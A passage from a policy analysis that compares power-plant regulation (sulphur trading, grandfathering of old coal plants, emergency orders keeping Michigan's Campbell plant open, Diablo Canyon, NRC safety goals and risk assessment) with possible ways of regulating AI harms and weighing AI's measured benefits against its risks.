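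An operating permit, usually issued by the state, combines a plant's limits and monitoring duties in one document. The government can fine an owner who breaks them, and private citizens can sue. The limits are meant to apply all the time. The Act's definition of an emission limitation, which the D.C. Circuit (2025) quoted, includes the word "continuous". But in the same case the court overturned the EPA's decision to abolish a defence for operators who exceed certain limits in an emergency.

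### Buying and selling the right to pollute

In 1990 Congress capped power plants' total emissions of sulphur dioxide, which was causing acid rain, and divided each year's total into one-ton allowances. At the end of the year, an owner had to hand over an allowance for every ton that the plant's monitors had recorded. Owners could sell spare allowances or save them for later, and those who had too few paid a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation.

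Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons of sulphur, and the government wants to halve the total. Removing a ton costs plant A $200 and plant B $1,000. If each must cut 5,000 tons, A spends $1 million and B spends $5 million, for a total of $6 million. With trading, A might cut 9,000 tons for $1.8 million and B only 1,000 tons for $1 million. Total emissions still fall to 10,000 tons, but the cost drops to $2.8 million. If B buys the 4,000 allowances it needs from A at $500 each, A makes a profit of $200,000 instead of spending $1 million, and B spends $3 million instead of $5 million.

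The cap worked well. In a 2013 history of the programme, the economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reported that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25 per cent. Emissions fell partly because the railways, after deregulation, had begun to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming more cheaply.

Trading itself benefited the public less than the example suggests. Ron Chan and colleagues (2018) estimated that trading saved about $200 million in 2002, compared with a uniform limit that produced the same total emissions. But they found that health damage was $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had kept to its own allowances. Plants in the crowded East had bought allowances from plants further west, so the pollution reached more people. In the example above, plant B's neighbours breathe the fumes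 from 9,000 tons instead of 5,000.

Court rulings later pushed the EPA towards separate limits for each state, which restricted trading between them. By 2012 the original allowances were almost worthless.

### Why old plants stayed open

In the 1970 Act, Congress applied the strict federal technology limits to new plants and largely exempted existing ones. Exempting existing plants or products from rules that apply to new ones is called grandfathering. The exemption seemed reasonable at the time because adding equipment to an old plant is expensive, and legislators expected the old plants to close soon.

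The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old coal plants open, because a new plant needed costly pollution controls while an old one could keep making cheap electricity without them. Randy Nelson and colleagues (1993) studied 44 American electricity companies between 1969 and 1983 and estimated that the difference between the rules for new and old plants had raised the average age of the companies' plants by about three years. They did not find a statistically significant increase in emissions, so the evidence that grandfathering kept plants open is stronger than the evidence that it made the air dirtier in those years.

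The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45 per cent of fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 but 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. These figures don't isolate the effect of the exemption, because the older units mostly burned coal while many newer ones burned gas.

Congress had tried to limit the exemption in 1977 with the New Source Review programme. An owner who changed an old plant in a way that significantly raised its emissions would need a new permit and modern pollution controls. Routine maintenance didn't trigger these requirements, and owners and regulators spent decades arguing about what counted as routine maintenance. An owner could replace much of a plant one worn-out part at a time and describe each replacement as maintenance.

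They also argued about what counted as an increase. If an owner renovates a plant that often breaks down, the plant may emit no more per hour but run many more hours a year. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed the EPA to judge increases by annual emissions. By then the government had been suing utilities for several years. In a settlement that October, American Electric Power agreed to spend an estimated $4.6 billion on pollution controls at 16 plants.

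James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that when the government stepped up enforcement lawsuits, owners spent less on improving the plants most at risk of being sued. An owner who feared that an upgrade would subject a plant to the full rules could leave the plant unchanged.

Ending the special treatment of old plants was more effective. From 2000 the sulphur dioxide cap covered nearly all of them, so an old plant had to pay for its pollution like a new one. Mercury limits later applied to existing plants too. The Department of Energy has, however, ordered some plants to stay open past their retirement dates. The D.C. Circuit struck down one such order, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

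### The rise and repeal of the carbon rules

The Clean Air Act is harder to apply to carbon dioxide than to sulphur, because carbon dioxide spreads around the whole planet and one plant's share of the damage is tiny. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The EPA had refused to regulate them, and the Court told it to decide on scientific grounds whether they endanger people. In 2009 the agency concluded that six gases do. This "endangerment finding" concerned vehicles, but it also became the basis for later rules on power plants.

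President Obama's Clean Power Plan of 2015 relied on shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect and rejected its approach in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Court reasoned that Congress would have to clearly authorise such a large change to the power industry and hadn't done so. The EPA could still set limits based on what an individual plant can do to reduce its emissions.

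The Biden administration's 2024 standards followed from that ruling. Coal plants scheduled to run for the long term and new gas plants that run most of the time had to meet a limit based on capturing 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide from 2032. Coal plants with an earlier closing date could burn 40 per cent gas instead. The D.C. Circuit declined to block the standards in July 2024, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Unanimous Appeals Court Denies Attempt to Block Climate Pollution Standards* (2024), and the Supreme Court also declined that October.

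In February 2026 the Trump administration's EPA rescinded the 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for its greenhouse gas rules, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its proposal had also disputed the science, citing a report by five scientists chosen by the Department of Energy. A federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership when it convened them. The final version relied much more on legal arguments, as Nilsen reported in *Trump repeals EPA’s ability to regulate climate pollution* (2026). According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, and that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone.

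The February repeal did not cancel the power-plant rules, so in September the EPA separately removed the 2024 requirements for existing plants and the carbon-capture limits for new gas plants. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) notes that other standards for new plants remain, including efficiency requirements for gas turbines. The EPA justified this repeal mainly on technical grounds, finding that 90 per cent capture was too expensive and not adequately demonstrated. This was shrewd because judges still give agencies some leeway on technical findings but stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law in 2024.

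The EPA says the repeal will save the industry more than $300 billion. Critics argue that doubts about 90 per cent carbon capture do not justify requiring none, and NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA’s Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions* asks why the EPA did not consider 80 or 75 per cent. This objection is good because technology-based limits are supposed to follow what the technology can do.

A second proposal, also published in September, would remove the remaining greenhouse gas limits for power plants. The EPA claims that even if the whole American power sector stopped emitting, the effect on the climate would be negligible. By this reasoning, almost any source of a global pollutant could escape regulation, because each is small beside the total. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007 when it decided that Massachusetts had the right to sue, saying that regulators don't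 have to solve a huge problem in one step. But Nilsen notes in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (2026) that the five justices in that majority have left the Court, while three of the dissenters remain.

The lawsuits are at an early stage. In the case over the February repeal, the D.C. Circuit refused on 5 October to suspend the repeal or put the case on hold, and gave the parties 30 days to propose how they would file their arguments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. Jenner & Block's *EPA Endangerment Finding Repeal Upends Federal Climate Regulation* (2026) estimates that the litigation could take two years or more. Health and environmental groups challenged the power-plant repeal within hours of its publication, and twenty-one states sued on 1 October. The EPA is expected to finalise the wider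 proposal next year, according to Boston 25 News' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*. No court had ruled on the merits of the power-plant case by 3 November, according to Jones's *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* (2026). The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November.

Weaker federal rules may bring back lawsuits for damages. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked federal claims against power companies over their greenhouse gases because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating those gases. If the EPA has no such job, that reason no longer applies. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing oil companies under state law, and the Trump administration has sided with the companies, arguing that the EPA is the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. In *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*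 (2026), Chemnick explained that this argument is hard to reconcile with the EPA's claim that it has no authority over these gases. Eight justices heard the case on 5 October, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026). If they split evenly, Boulder's victory in the Colorado Supreme Court will stand.

### AI harms that resemble air pollution

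Some of the harm from AI accumulates over many cases, like the harm from air pollution. A criminal may use a chatbot to write thousands of convincing messages, and a pensioner who loses her savings to one of them will probably never learn which model wrote it. Fraud existed before AI, so the relevant measure is how much fraud AI adds, which no one can determine from a single case.

The damage can also come from people who do nothing wrong. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about a quarter relative to similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. The programmers who switched presumably got faster answers, but they no longer left a public record for others to read, and future AI models will have less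 human writing to learn from.

In *Two types of AI existential risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) takes the idea much further, arguing that many smaller AI harms could together weaken institutions until an otherwise manageable shock brings them down. This possibility is coherent, but we have no data comparable to Henneman's death records to test it against.

Job loss fits the pollution model less well. Economists usually treat pollution as an external cost, meaning harm to people other than the producer and its customers that is not included in the price. An employer who replaces staff with software harms them, but so does one who buys a better machine or moves to another town. A lost job, though painful, is mostly a change in who gets paid, and governments normally respond with unemployment benefits and retraining. Limiting automation would also prevent the lower prices it brings.

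### Could a government limit or tax them?

The easiest unit to charge for in AI is the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A tax on tokens would raise money, but it would give companies no reason to reduce harm, because a token in a scam message would be taxed the same as a token in a medical letter. Taxing a coal plant for its electricity instead of its sulphur would have the same problem. The owner would have no reason to install a filter, because the tax would be the same with or without one.

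Trading would be harder still, because a regulator would have to decide how much of one harm equals another, such as how many fake product reviews equal one stolen pension. That would be much more difficult than comparing tons of sulphur dioxide, and even those were not interchangeable, since a ton near New York did more damage than a ton in a thinly populated state.

The technology-based limits are more promising because they don't require an agreed measure of harm. The EPA can ask what the cleanest plants achieve and require others to match it. A regulator could likewise run the same fraud requests through every major AI service, count how many each carries out, and require the worst to approach the best. It would also have to check for wrongly refused requests, or companies could pass by making their models useless. Such a limit would have the same gap as the particle limit for coal plants,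 because a service with a low failure rate and a billion users can still help many criminals.

A government can also make someone other than the AI company pay for fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Nobody has to prove that an AI model wrote the message, or which one. The banks pay more when fraud rises, so they have a reason to detect it. This works only when the harm passes through a company that can see it and afford to pay, which is usually not the case for false information.

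### Exempting old and small models

Lawmakers have already begun to grandfather AI. The EU's AI Act gives general-purpose models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption is much closer to the American treatment of old coal plants.

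Companies have less reason to keep an old product running in AI than in electricity. A coal plant can make the same electricity for 50 years, while newer chatbots soon outperform an old one, so competition will retire many exempt models anyway. But a company may keep using old hiring software that is built into its daily work and that it has little reason to replace. The software's owner would face the same choice as coal plant owners under New Source Review, and might avoid a useful improvement because it would subject the system to the full rules. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting companies fix safety faults without losing the exemption, and by giving every exemption an end date, as the EU has done for general-purpose models.

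An end date has little effect on models whose weights are already public. Unlike a utility, which can fit a scrubber to an old chimney, a developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people have downloaded.

Exempting AI models below a certain amount of training computation creates a different problem, because newer models can do more with the same computation. The sulphur dioxide programme could sensibly leave out most generators of 25 megawatts or less, since a small generator stays small. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations less than three years later with about 6 × 10²³ operations, well below that threshold.

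Regulators could lower the threshold over time, but the rules would then cover more and more small developers. Training computation is also a poor guide to diffuse harms, because a model trained with little computation can write convincing scam messages. The number of people who use a service is probably a better guide. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes this approach, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society.

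## Which benefits have justified continued operation?

Governments let coal plants keep running despite their smoke because people needed the electricity. Reactor owners make the same argument to legislatures, state utility commissions and the Department of Energy. They don't make it to the NRC, which is not allowed to excuse a plant's risks on the grounds that the plant is useful.

The benefit of keeping a plant open depends on what would replace it. Keeping a reactor open saves many lives if coal would replace it, but few if wind would.

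### Reliability, price, security and jobs

Officials most often cite reliable supply. American reactors produce more than 90 per cent of what they would if they ran nonstop at full power, and coal and gas plants can usually run when demand peaks. To measure how much a plant contributes to reliability, grid planners simulate many years of weather, demand and breakdowns with and without the plant. The usual American target is no more than one day of shortage in ten years. But plants that planners count on can fail together. In February 2021 a freeze in Texas knocked out gas wells, gas and coal plants, wind turbines and one of the state's four reactors.

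Keeping an old plant can also be cheaper than replacing it, because customers have already paid for most of its construction. When the San Onofre nuclear plant in southern California shut unexpectedly in 2012, gas plants replaced most of the lost power. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman (2016) estimated that the closure raised the cost of generating electricity by $350 million in the first year and added 9 million tons of carbon dioxide. But an old plant that needs constant repairs may cost more than its replacement.

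Energy security depends mostly on fuel supply. A reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, and a coal plant can store several weeks' supply, while most gas plants depend on a pipeline. But nuclear power can still depend on foreign suppliers. In 2023, Russia provided about a quarter of the enrichment for American reactors.

Jobs are a weaker reason to keep a plant running. Customers pay the workers' wages through their electricity bills, and replacement plants also employ people. But a closure can devastate the town around a plant, which helps explain why politicians fight over individual plants.

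### Deaths per unit of electricity

Nuclear power's advocates add that it avoids air pollution and carbon emissions. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research website, has compiled widely used estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity, which is roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
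| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The fossil-fuel figures come mainly from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. They used European research that estimated how much pollution plants emit, how it spreads and how many extra deaths it causes. The wind and solar figures count deaths from accidents, such as falls during installation. For nuclear power, Ritchie counted about 430 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima, and divided the total by all the nuclear electricity generated since 1965. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths resulted from the evacuation.

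The Chernobyl death toll is disputed. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) predicted about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Their estimate would raise the nuclear figure to about 0.2, still less than a tenth of the figure for gas. The differences between nuclear, wind and solar are too small to mean much.

The coal figure depends heavily on which plants and years are counted. Dividing Henneman's estimates of American deaths by the electricity that coal plants produced gives about 22 deaths per terawatt-hour for 1999 to 2007, but about 2 for the much cleaner plants of 2020. The table also leaves out deaths from climate change.

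Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013), climate scientists then at NASA, used similar death rates to estimate that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that without reactors, coal would have supplied 95 per cent of the missing electricity and gas the rest. If gas had supplied all of it, the same method would give roughly a tenth as many deaths prevented. Critics objected that countries might have built renewables or saved energy instead.

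The assumption about coal is reasonable for much of that period. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut its reactors over safety problems, and Edson Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced the lost power almost one for one. Air pollution rose near those plants, and babies born in the most affected places weighed less. Studies of Germany's nuclear shutdown also found more deaths from air pollution. But these results are little help in predicting the effects of closing a reactor where new solar plants and batteries would replace it.

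### The coal plant that Michigan planned to close

J.H. Campbell is a 1,420-megawatt coal plant in western Michigan. In 2021 its owner, Consumers Energy, proposed to close it 15 years early. The company had to defend the plan to the Michigan Public Service Commission in a year-long case with dozens of other parties. In 2022 the commission approved a settlement that the Michigan Department of Attorney General expected to save customers nearly $600 million. According to Benesch, the regional grid operator, MISO, confirmed that there was enough replacement capacity. The plant was due to close on 31 May 2025.

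Eight days before that date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the department issue such orders in an emergency without notice or a hearing. The section also protects an owner from liability if obeying the order means breaking an environmental law. National Law Review counts 21 orders under this section between 1977 and 2024, all in response to short-term crises such as hurricanes, and 61 in the past two years.

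The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), the sixth to keep the Campbell coal plant open, cites retiring power plants, national defence and growing demand from data centres. AI's electricity use has thus become one of the reasons for keeping a coal plant open. The department also argued that a closed coal plant is hard to restart once its staff have left and dismantling has begun. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to every plant facing closure.

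The department says Campbell has prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives". Its best evidence is a winter storm in January 2026, when MISO declared the second of three emergency levels. According to the American Public Power Association, the department said the plant had produced more than 650 megawatts every day before and during the storm. That is less than half the plant's capacity and about 0.6 per cent of MISO's peak demand in winter 2025. The electricity was useful, but to prove that it prevented a blackout, the department would have to show that MISO had no other resources available.

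Other evidence is mixed. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, sees a high risk of shortages in the region over the next five years. But it lowered its risk rating for summer 2026 to "normal" without counting Campbell, as The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) points out.

From January to May 2026 the Campbell plant produced 28 per cent of what it could have at full power. At that rate it would generate about 3.4 terawatt-hours a year. If Campbell is about as deadly as the average American coal plant in 2020, its pollution kills about seven people a year. The net toll of keeping it open is that number minus any deaths the replacement plants would have caused.

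The financial cost is easier to establish. By the end of June 2026, the orders had cost Consumers Energy a net $259 million, after subtracting $239 million in revenue from selling the electricity, according to The Vanguard USA. The company expects to claim $303 million for the period up to the end of September, or a little over $600,000 a day, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy issues seventh order preventing Michigan coal plant closure*. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump administration illegally extends costly Michigan coal plant over a year past* reports that the company wants customers in 11 states, from Montana to Kentucky, to pay. How much it can recover is still in dispute before federal regulators.

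On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit struck down the first order 3–0. The judges held that an emergency under section 202(c) is a threat to the grid that needs an immediate response from the department because the state has not acted and will not act in time. A possible shortage with "no specifics about its potential severity, timing, location, or likelihood" did not qualify. But the danger can be years away. For example, a nuclear plant's need for urgent work now to avoid an outage in three years could count as an emergency if the state would not act.

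The ruling did not close the plant, because the order at issue had expired more than a year earlier and the department was already relying on later ones. The department asked for a rehearing on 26 October, arguing that the court had wrongly required it to defer to states (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). On 13 November it issued a seventh order (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*), which runs until 12 February 2027. The court refused the rehearing on 4 December (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*), but the department can still appeal to the Supreme Court.

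Consumers Energy had to convince an independent commission that Michigan could do without Campbell, but the department could order the plant to stay open without convincing anyone first. The court ruled almost 14 months after the first lawsuits, and it decided only whether there was a legal emergency. Nobody had to show that the extra reliability was worth $600,000 a day and the additional pollution.

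### California changes its mind about Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, on California's central coast, has two reactors and supplies nearly a tenth of the state's electricity. In 2016 its owner, PG&E, agreed with unions and environmental groups to close the reactors when their licences expired in 2024 and 2025. PG&E expected to need less round-the-clock power as solar generation grew and other suppliers took over many of its customers. The state's utility regulator approved the closure in 2018.

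Two years later, a heatwave left California short of electricity on two August evenings, and hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses lost power. New clean-energy projects were also running late. In September 2022 the legislature voted to let one reactor run until October 2029 and the other until October 2030, and to lend PG&E up to $1.4 billion.

The law required PG&E to update its assessment of earthquake risk, obtain renewed licences from the NRC and seek federal money to repay the loan. It also required the California Energy Commission to determine whether the state needed the plant. In 2023 the commission supported the extension because a heatwave or further delays could cause shortages. The utility regulator can order an earlier closure if, for example, new clean supplies make the plant unnecessary.

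Researchers at Stanford and MIT estimated in 2021 that running the plant until 2035 would cut emissions from California's power sector by more than 10 per cent and save $2.6 billion. So far, customers have mainly seen the cost. The regulator let PG&E collect $723 million from customers across the state for 2025 alone, although replacement power would also have cost money. By late 2025 California also had more than 15,000 megawatts of batteries, which can cover evening peaks for a few hours. The batteries weaken the reliability argument for keeping the plant open more than the climate argument, because gas plants would probably still replace some of its output if it closed.

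The NRC let the reactors run past their licences' original expiry dates while it reviewed PG&E's application, and in April 2026 it renewed both licences for 20 years. The 2022 law allows operation only until 2029 and 2030, so using the rest of the federal licences would require new state legislation.

California weighed the benefits of continued operation better than the federal government did at Campbell. Its legislature, which answers to the people who would pay, made the decision, set an end date and asked other agencies to check whether the state needed the plant. The safety review remained separate, so a shortage of electricity could not justify running an unsafe reactor. Nearby residents still bear most of the accident risk, while customers throughout the state get the electricity.

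### What AI has been shown to do

AI companies promise much larger benefits than researchers have measured. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. This is a forecast about future systems, so it can't justify the risks of a current model the way measured output can justify a power plant.

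In science, a 2026 study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a slightly narrower range of topics. The study can't show that AI caused the difference, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, and more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. The study also covers decades of older machine-learning methods.

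The evidence is better in medicine, and much of it is for specialised systems. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the group screened without AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that AI-supported screening was no worse. Earlier results showed that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

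General-purpose models have also helped doctors. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study found no significant improvement in how patients felt afterwards, and OpenAI had an interest in a good result.

Productivity gains are harder to establish. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots should be useful. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but official records showed almost no change in earnings or hours. The data ended in 2024, before companies had access to today's more capable AI agents.

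People may also value AI in ways that wages do not capture. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis asked Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which implies a benefit of about $97 billion a year for American users. Their question is close to the one about a power plant, because both concern what people would lose if an existing service stopped. But the estimate covers the loss of every generative AI service at once, and losing one company's model would matter much less.

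The clearest measured benefit for national security is in finding software flaws. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted, as well as 18 real flaws already in the software. Claims about military advantage are much harder to check because governments keep most of the evidence secret.

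### The added benefit of a stronger model

Keeping an existing model available is like keeping a plant open, since people already use it and its developer has some experience of how it fails. Training a stronger model is more like building a new plant to an untested design. Only the benefits that the new model adds should count in favor of training it. The Kenyan clinics' results, for example, don't count, because they came from a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

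A stronger model can add a large benefit. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then tried the stronger Mythos model and fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. This was not a controlled comparison, so some of the difference may come from a more thorough search. The added risk was also large. When Anthropic tested whether the models could turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos succeeded 181 times.

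Elsewhere, the gain from stronger models is less clear. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. In a later trial with newer tools, programmers from the first study appeared to be 18 per cent faster, with an uncertainty range of 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. METR reported in February 2026 that many programmers had avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

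### What would happen instead

Training a stronger model later instead of now means losing the benefits it would have provided during the delay. Suppose the model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. A six-month delay in training would result in 50,000 more deaths if it held up the treatment by the full six months. It might hold it up by less, because new drugs also need years of clinical trials. The possible loss of life is still a serious reason not to delay without a good prospect of making the model safer.

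An existing model is also easier to restart than a coal plant. Its developer can store the weights and resume service within days, without rehiring hundreds of workers or rebuilding a boiler. The Department of Energy's argument about irreversible closure is therefore weak when applied to AI, except where a pause would cause a company to lose its researchers or funding.

Sometimes a narrower system could provide the same benefit. A hospital that wants to read mammograms doesn't need a model that can also attack computer networks, so the Swedish trial is weak evidence for training a stronger general-purpose model. Narrow systems are a poorer substitute for general-purpose models in work that nobody can specify in advance, such as research across several fields.

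Companies and governments often name a third alternative, that a rival will build the model anyway. This may be true, but it reduces both the added risk and the added benefit of going ahead. If a rival would soon offer the same medical advances, a company can claim as benefits only their earlier arrival and any advantage from being more careful than the rival. Kharecha and Hansen's estimate of nuclear power's benefit likewise shrinks as the assumed replacement gets cleaner.

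A regulator could ask a developer for the details that the D.C. Circuit found missing at Campbell. The developer would have to explain which benefit it expected, how large it would be, when it would arrive, how likely it was, and why an existing or narrower model could not provide it. Some benefits of research are impossible to predict, so a strict version of this test would block useful work. But a company that wants to use expected benefits to justify a risk of catastrophe, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, should have to give more than a general forecast that its model will cure diseases.

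The people who benefit from a stronger model may differ from those it endangers. Free chatbots spread some of the gains widely, but investors and paying customers get much of the rest. A pandemic started with a model's help could kill people who had never used one. Limiting the most capable models to trusted partners reduces the chance of misuse but concentrates the early benefits. Large software companies can use them to fix security flaws in their products first, while a small hospital that runs old software may remain exposed if criminals obtain a similar model.

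## How safe is safe enough?

A regulator that allows a dangerous plant to run has to decide how much risk is acceptable. American law requires "adequate protection" from nuclear plants but doesn't define it numerically. At first, engineers had no method for estimating how often a reactor would have a severe accident, so nobody could have supplied a number. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) dates the first such method to 1975, when American utilities were already running dozens of reactors.

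### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

The method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Engineers list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, then multiply the probabilities and consequences of each. A sequence starts with a fault, such as the loss of electricity from the grid. At each later step a safety system either works or fails, so the possible outcomes branch into an "event tree". The table follows the worst branch of a small tree, with invented but plausible numbers.

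| Step | Chance at this step | How often events get this far |
|---|---|---|
| The grid supply fails | – | Once in 25 years |
| Both diesel generators fail | 1 in 2,500 | Once in 62,500 years |
| Nobody restores power before the core overheats | 1 in 4 | Once in 250,000 years |
| The containment building fails early | 1 in 10 | Once in 2.5 million years |

Each generator in this example fails once in 50 attempts. If the two fail independently, they fail together once in 2,500 attempts. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, they fail together about once in 430 attempts, and core damage becomes nearly six times as likely.

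A full assessment adds up thousands of branches. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes three levels of analysis. The first estimates the core damage frequency, which is the yearly probability of severe damage to a reactor's fuel. The second estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and the third estimates what that material does to people and land. Few plants maintain a third-level analysis because it takes so much work.

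The 1975 study had serious gaps. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, note that its data on equipment reliability were uncertain and that it overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The NRC backed away from the study in early 1979. But the study had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major dangers, and the accident at Three Mile Island that March involved both.

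### The NRC's safety goals

After Three Mile Island, official investigators urged the NRC to explain how safe a reactor should be. In 1986 it adopted two goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to make electricity.

The NRC then put numbers on these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

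White shows how these percentages become yearly figures. The NRC assumed that about 5 Americans in 10,000 die in accidents each year, and 0.1 per cent of that is 5 in 10 million. It assumed that about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, which gives 2 in a million.

The figures depend on national death rates from accidents and cancer. By 2022 the accident death rate had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, mainly because of drug overdoses, while the cancer death rate had fallen to about 1.4 in 1,000. Updating the figures automatically would let reactors cause more prompt deaths because more Americans were dying of overdoses. White suggests leaving overdoses out, since they may not be accidents to which people are "generally exposed".

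Engineers can't easily check a neighbour's risk against these figures, so they use targets for the plant itself. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

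NRC staff tested these targets with data from the Surry plant in Virginia. They estimated that in the worst early release, a person within a mile would have about a 3 per cent chance of dying soon afterwards. At the target frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for such releases, the risk is 3 in 10 million a year, below the goal of 5 in 10 million. For cancer, they estimated a 0.4 per cent chance of death after core damage with a bad release. At the target frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage, the risk is 4 in 10 million a year, a fifth of the goal.

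A plant can legally operate without meeting the safety goals. In 1990 the commissioners decided that PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards and told staff to use the goals to judge the regulations as a whole. If a plant is above the core damage target, the NRC expects any change its operator proposes on the basis of risk estimates to reduce the risk or leave it the same. When staff later tried to make the health goals a legal requirement in Part 53, the commissioners refused and let applicants propose their own measures.

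The goals also set limits only on deaths, not on contaminated land or lost homes. Fukushima would look minor by these measures, because radiation caused almost none of the deaths. NRC staff recognised the gap after Chernobyl, and after Fukushima the agency reviewed how it treats economic damage, but the policy has not changed since 1986.

### Does the record match the estimates?

Power reactors worldwide have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate the NRC aims for. Risk assessments for American plants typically give much lower rates, of a few per 100,000 reactor-years.

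One tsunami wrecked all three Fukushima reactors, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, for a total of three. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing three or more by now. The estimates could therefore be right, though the record gives some reason to suspect they are too low. Chernobyl is weaker evidence against them because American regulators would not have licensed its reactor's design. Partial meltdowns at smaller early reactors add to the evidence that the estimates are too low. Fukushima does too, because most assessments consider one reactor at a time and miss a disaster that hits several.

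Nobody can check the risk estimates for newer designs this way. According to the NRC history, these estimates are at least ten times lower than those for operating reactors. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors had a core damage frequency of one in a million per year, the average wait for a core damage accident would be 2,500 years.

### The British scheme

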